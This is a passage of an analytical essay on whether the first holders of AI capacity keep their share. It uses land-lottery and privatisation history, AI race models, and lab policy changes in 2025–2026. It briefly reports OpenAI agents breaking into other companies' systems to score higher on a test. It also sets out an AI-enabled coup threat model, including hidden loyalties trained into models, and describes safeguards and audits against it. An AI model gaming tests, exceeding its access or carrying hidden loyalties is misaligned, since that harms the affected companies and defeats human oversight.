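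The Coase theorem holds that if trading is cheap enough, an asset ends up in its most productive use whoever gets it first. Farms that were the wrong size should therefore have merged or split. To see how long this took, Bleakley and Ferrie compared average farm sizes with the original parcel sizes, county by county, from 1850 to 1970. To check whether the surveyors had simply chosen sizes that suited the local land, the researchers gave each county within 200 kilometres of the lottery area an imaginary parcel size, copied from the nearest lottery land. They then measured how much better the real parcel sizes predicted farm sizes than the imaginary ones did.

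Until about 1880, each extra acre in the original parcel meant roughly one extra acre in the average farm. The effect had halved by 1900 and disappeared by the middle of the twentieth century. Bleakley and Ferrie estimate that the badly sized parcels lowered land values by about 20% in the late nineteenth century.

Trade was slow because a farm can usually grow only by getting land from a neighbour. Suppose two neighbouring farms are each 10 acres too small, and the loss from being the wrong size rises with the square of the error. Each loses 100 units a year. If one sells 10 acres to the other, the buyer saves 100 units, but the seller is now 20 acres too small and loses 400 instead of 100. The seller's extra loss of 300 is more than the buyer's gain, so no price would satisfy both. Neighbours could also hold out for more money, and some had abandoned their land and could not be found.

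Alabama and Florida also divided much of their land into grids, but sold it piece by piece as buyers arrived, so a growing farm could expand into unclaimed land. Bleakley and Ferrie therefore attribute Georgia's slow adjustment to handing out all the land at once, not to the grid.

Legal limits on trade can have a similar effect. Turtle Talk's *Randall Akee on Checkerboarding and Coase* describes land in California that the federal government had divided in alternating blocks between the Agua Caliente tribe and a non-Indian owner. Restrictions on selling, mortgaging and leasing the tribe's blocks limited housing there, while the other blocks filled with homes. After the government relaxed the restrictions in 1959, the number of homes and property values on the tribe's land caught up.

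In Georgia, then, the way the state divided the land mattered for much longer than who received it. Similarly, if AI capacity starts out in five large blocks, there may still be five blocks long after the first holders' values have disappeared. That would matter because the number of owners affects how much luck matters compared with selection. The comparison is loose, though, because a farm's fields need to be next to each other, while a company can rent chips almost anywhere.

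### Voucher privatisation

After communism fell, Czechoslovakia and Russia gave their citizens vouchers to exchange for shares in state companies. The Czechoslovak scheme began very equally. Svejnar and Singer (1994) describe in *Using vouchers to privatize an economy* how 8.57 million adults in 1992 each paid a little under a third of an average month's wage for 1,000 points, which they could bid for shares in 1,491 companies. The shares on offer had a book value of about 35,000 crowns per person, or 35 times the price of the points.

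Control began to concentrate before the bidding opened. Citizens could place their points with any of 434 private investment funds, and they placed 72% of all points this way. Svejnar and Singer attribute this to a wish to spread risk when good information was scarce. The 13 largest funds received 56% of the points placed with funds, or about 40% of the total. Egerer's *Capital markets, financial intermediaries, and corporate governance* puts the share higher, at roughly half of all points for the ten largest funds.

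Trading then concentrated control further. In 1995 and 1996, investors swapped large numbers of shares directly or traded them outside the stock market, often in legally questionable ways, according to *Firm Ownership Structures* (Kočenda and Valachy, 2002). The paper followed 645 Czech companies from the voucher scheme and found that the largest owner's average stake rose from 39% in 1996 to 52% in 1999. Of the companies whose largest owner began with 35% or less, 60% had a largest owner above that level three years later. Of those whose largest owner began with more than 63%, 79% stayed above 63%. Among 105 companies outside the scheme, the average largest stake rose only from 33% to 38%, but these companies may have differed in other ways.

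These figures measure control within each company, so they don't show that a few people came to own the whole economy. They also leave out some ties between owners. Banks owned some of the funds, and the state still had major stakes in banks, so it kept some influence over companies it had given away.

Control of citizens' shares could also change hands without the citizens selling anything. IR Impact's *Governance Czech-Up* (1996) reported that the Austrian bank Creditanstalt had sold its fund management business to Agrobanka, the largest privately owned Czech bank. Agrobanka then managed the shares of people who had entrusted them to Creditanstalt. Most citizens who used funds were therefore never really owners, because they held a claim on profits but gave no instructions.

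In Russia, company insiders had the advantage from the start. About 500 active voucher funds collected 23% of the vouchers, according to Galbithink's *Voucher Privatization Funds in the Russian Federation*, but their stake in the privatised companies was only roughly 6%. Insiders and the state held far more. In *Investing in Insider-Dominated Firms*, Frydman, Pistor and Rapaczynski surveyed 148 of the funds, which held shares in about 5,000 companies, and concluded that the funds had little influence because insiders dominated the companies.

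The first allocation had lasting effects in Russia, but not through the equal vouchers. Fox and Heller (2000), in *Corporate Governance Lessons from Russian Enterprise Fiascoes*, trace the companies' later failures to the shares that went to insiders and to company boundaries that made no commercial sense. Kraakman, Black and Tarassova had supported rapid privatisation, but in *Russian Privatization and Corporate Governance* (2000) they came to think that it leads to massive self-dealing, in which managers and controlling shareholders divert a company's wealth to themselves, unless a country already has good institutions to prevent this.

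Treisman (2010), in *"Loans for Shares" Revisited*, finds that the loans-for-shares scheme of 1995–96 explains only a small part of Russia's rising inequality, though many people blame it. Under the scheme, banks lent the government money against stakes in major companies, and a few well-connected businessmen ended up with the stakes. Treisman agrees that the execution looked corrupt, but he finds that the stakes were a small fraction of the market. The biggest winners were managers who had already run industrial companies under the Soviet Union. Guriev and Rachinsky, in *The Role of Oligarchs in Russian Capitalism*, find that a small number of tycoons came to control a substantial share of the economy. The two findings are compatible, since the tycoons could have gained most of that share in other ways. The tycoons' holdings weren't secure. Under President Putin, assets gradually moved from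 billionaires associated with his predecessor to people with security-service backgrounds or personal ties to Putin.

### What AI would change

AI would probably make the biggest difference to how well people manage what they receive. A Georgian who couldn't run a farm, or a Czech voter who couldn't read a balance sheet, could leave the work to an obedient AI without giving control to a fund. This would remove one reason why equal shares became unequal. Impatient people could still spend their winnings, though, because an obedient AI would follow their instructions.

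AI could also change what happens when a holder dies. The Georgia winners' sons had no obligation to preserve the family's gains, and the advantage disappeared from the records in their generation. An owner with an AI successor that faithfully preserved the gains might never face such a break. The best guide would then be the winners' first 18 years after winning, when they kept their gains on average but individual fortunes varied widely.

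A winner who sold a parcel at a fair price was no poorer and could have bought another. But if the likeable owner sells AI capacity, the other four might refuse to sell any back, and money alone would not restore its influence. Although owners could agree never to sell, the Agua Caliente case suggests that such a rule can leave assets badly used for as long as it lasts.

AI could strengthen or weaken enforcement. AI systems could check every transaction for self-dealing, which Russian shareholders had no means of doing, but they would make the problem worse if the managers being checked controlled them. Proposals to give every citizen a share in AI face this difficulty, since the shares might come with no power to instruct the systems. Enforcement also depends on whoever has authority over the holders. Georgia protected the winners' titles to land whose earlier holders it had helped to remove.

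None of these cases involved a group as small as five owners or a share as large as most of the world's AI capacity. In Georgia, good and bad luck could average out across some 18,000 winners, which it would not do among five owners. The longest of these records covers only about 150 years. None of the researchers measured what the holders valued, so even a fortune that lasted might have come to serve different ends. Most holders, like a man with 160 acres in Georgia, also owned too little to change property law, but an owner with a fifth of the world's AI capacity might have a large say in the laws that decide whether it keeps that capacity.

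## How competition changes owners who are never replaced

An owner with a fifth of the world's AI capacity may be able to defend its share for a very long time. But even if it keeps its share and its values, its rivals can effectively decide what it does. This is the main gap in the argument for focusing on the first holders. Weak selection doesn't mean weak competition, because shares also stay stable when every owner has given in to the same pressure.

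### A race that leaves shares unchanged

Two owners each hold half of the world's AI capacity, and each is building a much more powerful system. Each can test its system carefully or cut the tests to finish sooner. If both are careful, there is a 2% chance of a disaster that ruins them both. Each owner that cuts its tests adds eight percentage points to that chance. If only one owner cuts its tests, it ends up with 60% of the capacity.

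The table shows an owner's expected share, counting a disaster as zero. For example, an owner that cuts its tests while its rival is careful has a 90% chance of holding 60%, so its expected share is 54%.

| | Rival is careful | Rival cuts its tests |
|---|---|---|
| Owner is careful | 49% | 36% |
| Owner cuts its tests | 54% | 41% |

Cutting the tests gains an owner five points whatever the rival does, so both owners cut them. Each still finishes with half, as they would if both had been careful, but the chance of disaster rises from 2% to 18%, and each owner's expected share falls from 49% to 41%. Economists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

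Competition has put strong pressure on both owners, but their shares don't show it, and neither has changed its mind about anything. If one had insisted on careful tests, its odds against its rival would have fallen by a third, and after five such races it would hold only about 12% of the capacity. Each owner avoids that loss by copying its rival, as the strategy-stealing argument recommends. The copying prevents selection but makes the disaster more likely.

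Incentive pressure may not last. If the race ends safely, the owners can go back to doing what they want, and who they are matters again. But nobody recovers if the race ends in disaster, and some rivalries may never end. An owner may also come to believe in what it first did reluctantly, which would turn incentive pressure into value change.

The owners' values also affect whether they race at all. If each cared about its rival's capacity as much as its own, cutting tests would only add risk. With the numbers above, both owners are careful as long as each values its rival's capacity more than about 38% as much as its own. A reformer could therefore stop this race by replacing one owner with another whose values were closer to its rival's, even if those values weren't good.

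### More teams and more information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) calculates how much teams reduce their precautions when several of them race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures *enmity* between teams. At e = 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

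In the simplest version, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, so all n teams choose the same safety level s. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to the team and losing is worth s(1 − e), a difference of se, so the expected gain is ε × se/µ. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster, an expected loss of ε/n. The gain equals the loss when s = µ/(en). If n = 5, e = 1 and µ = 4, then s = 0.8 and the chance of disaster is 20%. If µ is at least en, every team takes full precautions.

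When everybody's capability is public, the leader only has to worry about the runner-up. If the leader's safety level is s and its lead is Δ, the runner-up can overtake only by lowering its own safety to s − Δ or less, so its AI would work with probability s − Δ at best. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). Overtaking isn't worthwhile as long as s is no more than Δ/e, so the leader sets s to Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. At e = 1, the chance of disaster is 10% with a lead of 0.9 and 90% with a lead of 0.1.

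The next table uses the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with µ = 4. At that value, abandoning all precautions gives the same advantage as a gain in capability equal to a quarter of its full range.

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Only its own | 8% | 33% | 4% |
| Everybody's | 23% | 45% | 27% |

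More teams usually mean more risk, but extra teams make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. At µ = 10 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams.

In the model, the race is safest when capabilities are unknown, because a team that doesn't know it is in a close race has less reason to take risks. But Armstrong and colleagues point out that keeping capabilities secret makes it harder to build the trust teams need to agree on anything.

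Halving enmity among five teams lowers the risk about as much as removing three of them. Both changes concern who holds AI, but neither requires the holders to be good. In all three versions the most capable team wins, as it would if every team took full precautions. Since capability is random, each of the n teams has a 1/n chance of winning. Competition therefore determines how likely the win is to end in disaster, but luck still decides which team wins.

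The model leaves out a lot. It has one race with one winner, and its teams calculate perfectly and cannot make agreements.

### What an agreement can fix

The two owners who cut their tests would both prefer to have an enforceable agreement that preserved the tests. Carlsmith considers this kind of negative-sum competition an easier problem than a locust, which wants what an agreement would ban. The remedy is coordination, and he hopes better technology will make promises more credible.

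The difference also affects whether it makes sense to hold back first. Restraint may persuade a rival that dislikes the race to hold back too, but a rival that enjoys the race will take the lead.

Teams that hate each other can still have reason to agree on precautions. Each of the five teams with e = 1 and unknown capabilities considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each has a 20% chance of winning, and expects a payoff of 0.16 from the race but 0.20 if all five take full precautions, so all five should want the agreement. Public information about capabilities can remove this common interest, because a team that knows it is behind gains nothing from the leader's success and has no reason to sign.

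Even a rival that doesn't fear the disaster might agree to test carefully in exchange for more capacity. Suppose one of the two owners belongs to a creed that doesn't mind if the world ends. It holds half the capacity whether or not both owners test carefully, so it gains nothing from an agreement that only requires careful testing. But the other owner could give it up to eight percentage points of the world's capacity in return for careful testing and still do better than in the race. If the creed wanted the disaster, perhaps no amount of capacity would be enough. A reformer could then do more by keeping AI away from the creed than by drafting a better treaty.

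### When companies and states stop needing people

Incentives can also make owners behave better than they would like to. Kulveit and colleagues argue that modern institutions serve people largely because they depend on them. Wages make up about 60% of US output and consumer spending about 70%, so companies need people as both workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. States funded mainly by oil need their citizens less, and so tend to listen to them less. Ideas have also needed people to hold and spread them, which limits the damage they can do, because a creed that ruins its followers usually disappears with them.

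AI could remove these dependencies one by one, even if every system does as it is told. Companies would replace workers with machines because machines are cheaper. Governments would automate their armies and offices because rival governments were doing so. At first, people might grow richer while having less and less say over what the economy produces. In the extreme case, machines would outbid people for land and energy.

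People also can't count on one institution to protect them from another. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everybody an income, it makes up for lost wages. But citizens then rely on a state that no longer needs their support. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden, because people's welfare now depends on the government continuing to care about them.

This argument supports both views of what a reformer should do. A government might run good schools only because it needs skilled taxpayers. Once machines generate the tax revenue, it would close the schools. Its values wouldn't have changed, but it would have lost its incentive to behave well. A government that cared about children would keep the schools open, and in a fast-growing economy the cost would soon be a tiny part of its budget. So what owners want matters more as they need people less. But even a caring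 government may have to hand over its army and planning to machines if its neighbours do, which is a reason to work on the competition.

In online discussions of the paper, critics replied that owners with obedient AI would foresee all this. They could ask their systems what would happen if they carried on and, if the answer was bad, how to prevent it. The critics also pointed out that most shareholders know little about what their companies do, yet the companies still work for their benefit. They therefore thought it more likely that a few people would become enormously powerful than that everybody would lose control. One asked for a plausible step-by-step story in which the shareholders lose their money and no politician wins an election by objecting.

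Others doubted that an AI would supply wisdom its owner lacked. People want contradictory things, such as a good future and not having to think about it. An AI that respects the second wish is still obedient, even if its owner ends up miserable or dead. Owners who do listen to their AI might keep their influence, which would limit the loss, but if only 1% of people listened, the loss could be a hundredfold.

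Foresight also doesn't solve the two-owner race. Both owners know exactly what will happen, but each cuts its tests anyway because it can't bind the other. They still need an agreement, though good advice might help them design it and check that both are keeping it.

With five owners holding most of the world's AI, the concentration of power that the critics expect has already happened. Kulveit and colleagues' argument then applies mainly to everyone else, whose treatment depends on what the five owners want and how far competition among them lets them act on it.

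### Customers, regulators and recruits

Some people find competition more reassuring because they expect markets and regulation to shape the values of AI systems more than the developers' own morals do. A company that ignores its customers loses them to one that doesn't, and every company has to obey the law. They also expect AI to keep improving gradually, so there will be no single moment when the makers of the first truly general system decide what it values. If they are right, reformers should worry less about the character of the people running AI companies and more about market structure and law.

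The argument allows that ownership of AI may become concentrated. Training and running AI is much cheaper per unit at a large scale, so a few firms may become very hard to displace. A government might take over the industry, or developers might become rich enough to influence politics directly. Five owners with nearly all the world's AI capacity would be an extreme case of such concentration. Customers also influence only the systems they pay for, so an owner can sell a polite, law-abiding assistant while its private systems follow quite different instructions. Customers' influence depends on having money to spend, which most people may not have if wages collapse. Market pressure is therefore likely to be strongest in the early years, while AI companies still need the public's money.

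Competition for staff can also reward caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a "Race to the Top". When somebody joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few recruits do this, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

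Amodei admits that this works best for the leading company, and that leading speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices. If even the best practices are inadequate, as Mowshowitz believes, the improvement in practices does not justify encouraging the race to superintelligence.

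### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. Its founders wrote that it could focus on benefiting humanity because it didn't have to earn a return. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if another careful project came close to building human-level AI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. A year later, OpenAI said it would need billions of dollars for computing and staff, and set up a company in which the first investors could earn up to 100 times their stake. In October 2025 that company became a public benefit corporation, a business with a legal duty to consider its stated mission as well as its shareholders. It now had ordinary shares and no cap on returns. The non-profit kept the power to appoint its directors and held about 26% of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft.

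OpenAI's owner and mission formally changed little, because the non-profit still controlled the company, but its conduct changed a great deal. OpenAI started with no investors to satisfy and came to need them to keep competing. Its own explanation, that it could not pursue its mission without the money, clearly describes incentive pressure.

But there was also turnover at OpenAI. In November 2023 the non-profit's directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Almost all the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and most of those directors lost their seats. If the owner is whoever gives the instructions, this dispute partly replaced the owner. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of OpenAI's later conduct came from pressure and how much from the change of directors.

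Google's leadership was more stable. In 2018, Google pledged not to develop AI for weapons after thousands of employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project that analysed drone footage. It dropped the pledge in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior executive, explained the new principles by citing a global competition for AI leadership, which they thought democracies should win.

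The same two founders held most of the voting power in Google's parent company throughout, so the owner didn't change. Whether Google's values changed depends on why it made the pledge. If it sincerely wanted to stay out of weapons, either it changed its mind or rivalry pushed it to act against its wishes. If it mainly wanted to calm its staff, it was responding to pressure in 2018 as well as in 2025, and its values may have had little to do with either decision. Dropping the pledge shows that Google wanted the option of building weapons, but not that it built any.

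### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's case is better documented. In 2023 it published a policy that set safety requirements for increasingly capable models. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, the company committed to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic replaced that commitment in February 2026.

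Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem". If one developer paused while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen, so it was changing its promise because of pressure it expected.

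In a separate announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which weakened the case for asking others to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. And some of the strictest requirements might be impossible for any company to meet alone. For example, a RAND report had found that the highest standard of security against theft by the most capable governments was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

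Not all of these reasons come from competition, since ambiguous tests would trouble even a company with no rivals. But that company could respond by waiting, and competition makes waiting harder. Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive told TIME it didn't make sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The new policy still promises delays in some cases, but these depend on what other companies do. Anthropic says it will delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make such an argument and its own protections are worse. It doesn't promise to delay if careless rivals are close behind.

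In the two-owner race, an owner that cared only about its expected share would cut its tests even if its rival was careful, because it would gain five points. Anthropic promised not to do this. The policy therefore fits an owner that still values safety but doesn't want to be the only one giving up share for it, so perhaps Anthropic changed its conduct but not its values. But a company that had stopped caring about safety could have made the same promise, because it may never have strong enough evidence about every competitor to be held to it.

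The commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believed it had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no AI company's safety promises could be trusted, since other companies were unlikely to keep promises that Anthropic would not. That distrust would itself do harm, because companies that can't believe each other's promises will find it harder to reach the agreement that would let all of them be careful.

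### Six weeks in November

Nine months later, Anthropic voluntarily delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted more time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

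In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a race is most dangerous when it is close and everyone can see who is ahead. The leader of such a race would be expected to take few precautions, but Anthropic took an extra one. Incentive pressure had evidently left it some freedom to act on its values, though how much depends on what it lost through the resulting delay.

Anthropic may have given up much less of its position than a six-week delay would imply. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a forecast from the AI Futures Project, a group that models AI development, that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The forecasters thought this was a slight underestimate. The effect is so small because Anthropic's other research continued during the delay. Better security could still be worth having even if it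 didn't postpone dangerous capabilities at all.

Anthropic also said that, as an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Lifland estimates that if this continued throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's forecasting model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. During each wait, researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic to a driver who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the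 Grand Canyon.

Amodei had set a much higher target. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time well. He didn't expect Anthropic to gain that time alone. The only one of his three proposed steps that Anthropic could take by itself was to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Common limits on the pace of progress would need cooperation from the other companies in democratic countries, and probably from their governments. A global slowdown would also need cooperation from authoritarian governments.

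Others in the industry seem to want something similar, as they would if the race were negative-sum. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its training after its AI agents broke into other companies' systems while trying to score higher on a test. Altman said afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", and some OpenAI researchers signed a petition for a coordinated slowdown. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary pauses were a good first step, but that the industry needed predictable pacing that others could verify.

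Rivalry between countries may be harder to resolve. Amodei rejects a complete pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In the race model, this is high enmity, which makes teams take more risks, though they can sometimes still gain from an agreement. Lifland thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China, because making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead.

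Anthropic did not change hands between February and November, and it professed the same concern for safety throughout. In that time it withdrew a promise to pause, then delayed training a model when it could have started. By these forecasts, it has gained days or weeks by acting alone.

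## Changing who holds AI capacity

A reformer who wants better holders of AI capacity first has to identify the current ones. In late 2026, who they are depends on what counts as holding. Some companies own the chips, others decide what the most capable systems do with them, and a government may be able to take both the chips and control of the systems by force.

### Owning, directing and seizing

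Google owns the most AI chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip), or roughly a quarter of the world's AI computing power. All Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips, which may make up a third of the AI computing power in China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the computing power added since 2022 is located in the United States and about 10% in China.

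The companies that direct the most advanced systems are a different group. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers used in December 2025, regardless of who owned it. The table shows those estimates as shares of the world total, which is about 20 million H100 equivalents based on Google's figures.

| Developer | Computing power used (H100 equivalents) | Share of world total | Main owners of the chips | Who can choose the directors |
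|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 9% | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave | The non-profit OpenAI Foundation |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 8% | Google | Google's two founders, who have most of the votes |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 6% | Amazon, Google | A trust (four of seven) and the founders (three) |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 5% | Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, who has most of the votes |
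| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 3% | SpaceX | Elon Musk, who has most of the votes |

These are rough estimates, and DeepMind's true figure could be from 1 million to 2.5 million. Together the five used less than a third of the total. According to Epoch AI, much of the rest goes to cloud customers and to systems that choose advertisements and posts.

The US government directs little of this capacity, but most of it is in the United States. In February 2026, President Trump ordered all US agencies to stop using Anthropic's Claude, and the defence secretary declared the company a supply chain risk (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In August, a judge ordered the Pentagon to rescind the blacklisting, which the judge called illegal retaliation for the company's criticism of the administration, according to The Information. The court stopped the government even though it had withdrawn its business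 and had not tried to take the models, but a government that ignored its courts would have more options.

Today's holdings are not settled either. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world's total keeps growing at that rate, the chips now in use will make up 40% of it after one year, 16% after two and 6% after three. An owner that has a quarter of the total now and stops buying would have 4% after two years. Anyone who wants to change the allocation should therefore care much more about who will buy the next chips, and who will direct them, than about who has the present ones.

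### Votes, trusts and foundations

Anthropic, which went public in November 2026, shows how far control of a company can be separated from ownership. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, describes a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters but no right to profit. A company belonging to the seven co-founders holds this share. A second special share lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake, elect and remove a majority of the directors. Business partners that hold shares mostly have no votes.

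In *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that Amazon and Google, which supply most of Anthropic's chips, are among the partners without votes. Issuing new stock cannot dilute the founders' share of the vote. Four of the seven founders can control the shareholder vote if they agree, but without a majority among the founders, their shared votes split the way the public's do. The founders would keep that control even after giving away most of their own stock, and each has pledged to give away 80%. The trust's share never expires, but the founders' share disappears if the number of founders still at the company stays below three for 90 days.

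Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic while they stay, because they and the employees can together overrule the trust, and that the trust will run it after enough founders leave. For a reformer thinking in decades, who the future trustees are may therefore matter more than who the founders are. In October 2026 the four serving trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist.

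People who can choose a company's directors can't necessarily instruct its AI. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asked who at Anthropic would have the final say on releasing a powerful but possibly dangerous model, and found no clear answer in the prospectus. OpenAI's rules are more explicit. The chief executive or a delegate decides whether a model is safe enough to release, but a committee of the non-profit can halt the release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. California's attorney general obtained that power for the committee in 2025, as part of the deal that let OpenAI restructure.

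Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company they oversee, which may make them reluctant to use such powers. Two exceptions are the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, and Paul Christiano, who named the strategy-stealing assumption and joined the foundation's board in September 2026. Christiano can observe the company board's meetings but cannot vote. When OpenAI's directors used their formal power to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, a staff revolt and pressure from investors forced most of them off the board. A reformer's formal power of appointment may therefore work only while the people who build the systems accept it.

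### Preventing a coup

The largest possible change to the allocation of AI capacity would be for one group to take all of it. In an AI-enabled coup, a small group inside a government, an AI company or both would use AI systems to seize a state. With obedient AI systems, the group would not have to rely on soldiers and officials, who can refuse to help. It might get control of these systems openly, because the army's systems are built to obey one commander. It might also do so secretly, by training a hidden loyalty into systems that others will later deploy, or by keeping the best model to itself for a few months.

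Each route suggests a safeguard. Governments can require military systems to reject unlawful orders, and can require several people to approve any change to those systems' instructions. Outside auditors can search models for hidden loyalties before an army or ministry uses them. Developers can give other companies, courts and legislatures early access to capable models, so that nobody has sole use of them for long. These safeguards deliberately limit obedience. A machine that rejects unlawful orders partly follows whoever writes the law, so the legislature becomes one of its owners.

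How much a coup would lower the reformer's expected score depends on who carries it out. In the example of five equal owners, the score is 100 if a likeable owner eventually prevails and 40 otherwise. With one likeable owner and fair luck, the expected score is 52. If there is also a 20% chance that one owner seizes everything, and each of the five is equally likely to do so, the expected score is still 52, because each owner's chance of prevailing is unchanged and the coup only settles the outcome sooner. If the likeable owner would never attempt a coup, the expected score is 49.6. If the kind of person who attempts one would produce a future that scores 0, the expected score falls to 41.6, and halving the chance of a coup would raise it by 5.2 points.

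So by this measure, the reason to prevent coups is that plotters are likely to be worse than the average owner, since taking power illegally requires ruthlessness.

### Limits, exclusions and wider ownership

The biggest campaign to change who holds AI is the American effort to keep advanced chips out of China. It seems to be working, in the sense that Chinese companies' share of the world's AI computing power has fallen. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% by 2028 if it can't buy foreign memory. But Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about as much computing power as SpaceXAI was using. The controls also leave a larger share of the total in American hands, so whether they improve the allocation depends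 on what one thinks of the American holders.

A legal limit on size need not single out any company. If governments forbade any company to own more than 20% of the world's AI computing power, the rule would currently restrict only Google. But it might achieve little, because Google could sell chips to a cloud company, rent them back, and control as much computing power as before. To work, a limit would have to count all the computing power a company uses, including what it rents, and treat companies under common control as one. No leading developer is close to 20% by that measure yet, so legislators could pass the rule before it restricted any company powerful enough to block it.

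Other proposals would spread ownership much more widely, for instance through a public fund that holds shares in AI companies for every citizen. Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, published in May 2026, added to the pressure for wider ownership by condemning the concentration of power and data in a few private hands. But a share of the profits doesn't necessarily come with a say in how a company is run, as Czechs and Russians discovered with their privatisation vouchers. Anybody can now buy Anthropic's public shares, but public shareholders will never hold more than 49.9% of the votes, however many shares they buy. The company has also put about 5% of its stock, all of it non-voting, into a fund for public benefit.

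Governments could instead hand out the capacity itself. If 20 million H100 equivalents were shared equally among some 8.2 billion people, there would be one chip for every 410 people, and each person could use it for three and a half minutes a day. If capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, there would be a whole chip for everyone in less than seven years. Each person could then give instructions to a machine, which a shareholder cannot do. People might still sell their allotment, or hand it to a manager who voted or traded on behalf of millions. A law against selling would slow that down, but it would leave much of the capacity with people who have little use for it.

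### Dividing the stars

All these measures change shares, but later luck or competition could reverse those changes. A division of space might last much longer, because defenders could have a far greater advantage over attackers between stars than they do on Earth.

Suppose an attacker has to spend k units of capacity to overcome each unit a defender holds. An owner with a share s of the total can then hold out against everybody else combined if k × s > 1 − s, or equivalently s > 1/(k + 1). At k = 1, only an owner with over half of the total is safe. At k = 10, a share of about 9% is enough, so five equal owners are each safe from the other four. An owner with 1% could still lose, but few attackers would think it worthwhile to spend 10% of the world's capacity to capture 1%.

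Distance should make k large. A ship travelling at nine tenths of the speed of light has to stop before it can capture anything, and stopping would use up 77% of its mass even with a perfect rocket that turned all its fuel into light. The defender can use the entire energy output of a star against the ship, and may destroy what it cannot hold so that the attacker gains nothing. Beyond a certain distance, seizure becomes impossible because the expansion of the universe will eventually carry distant galaxies out of one another's reach.

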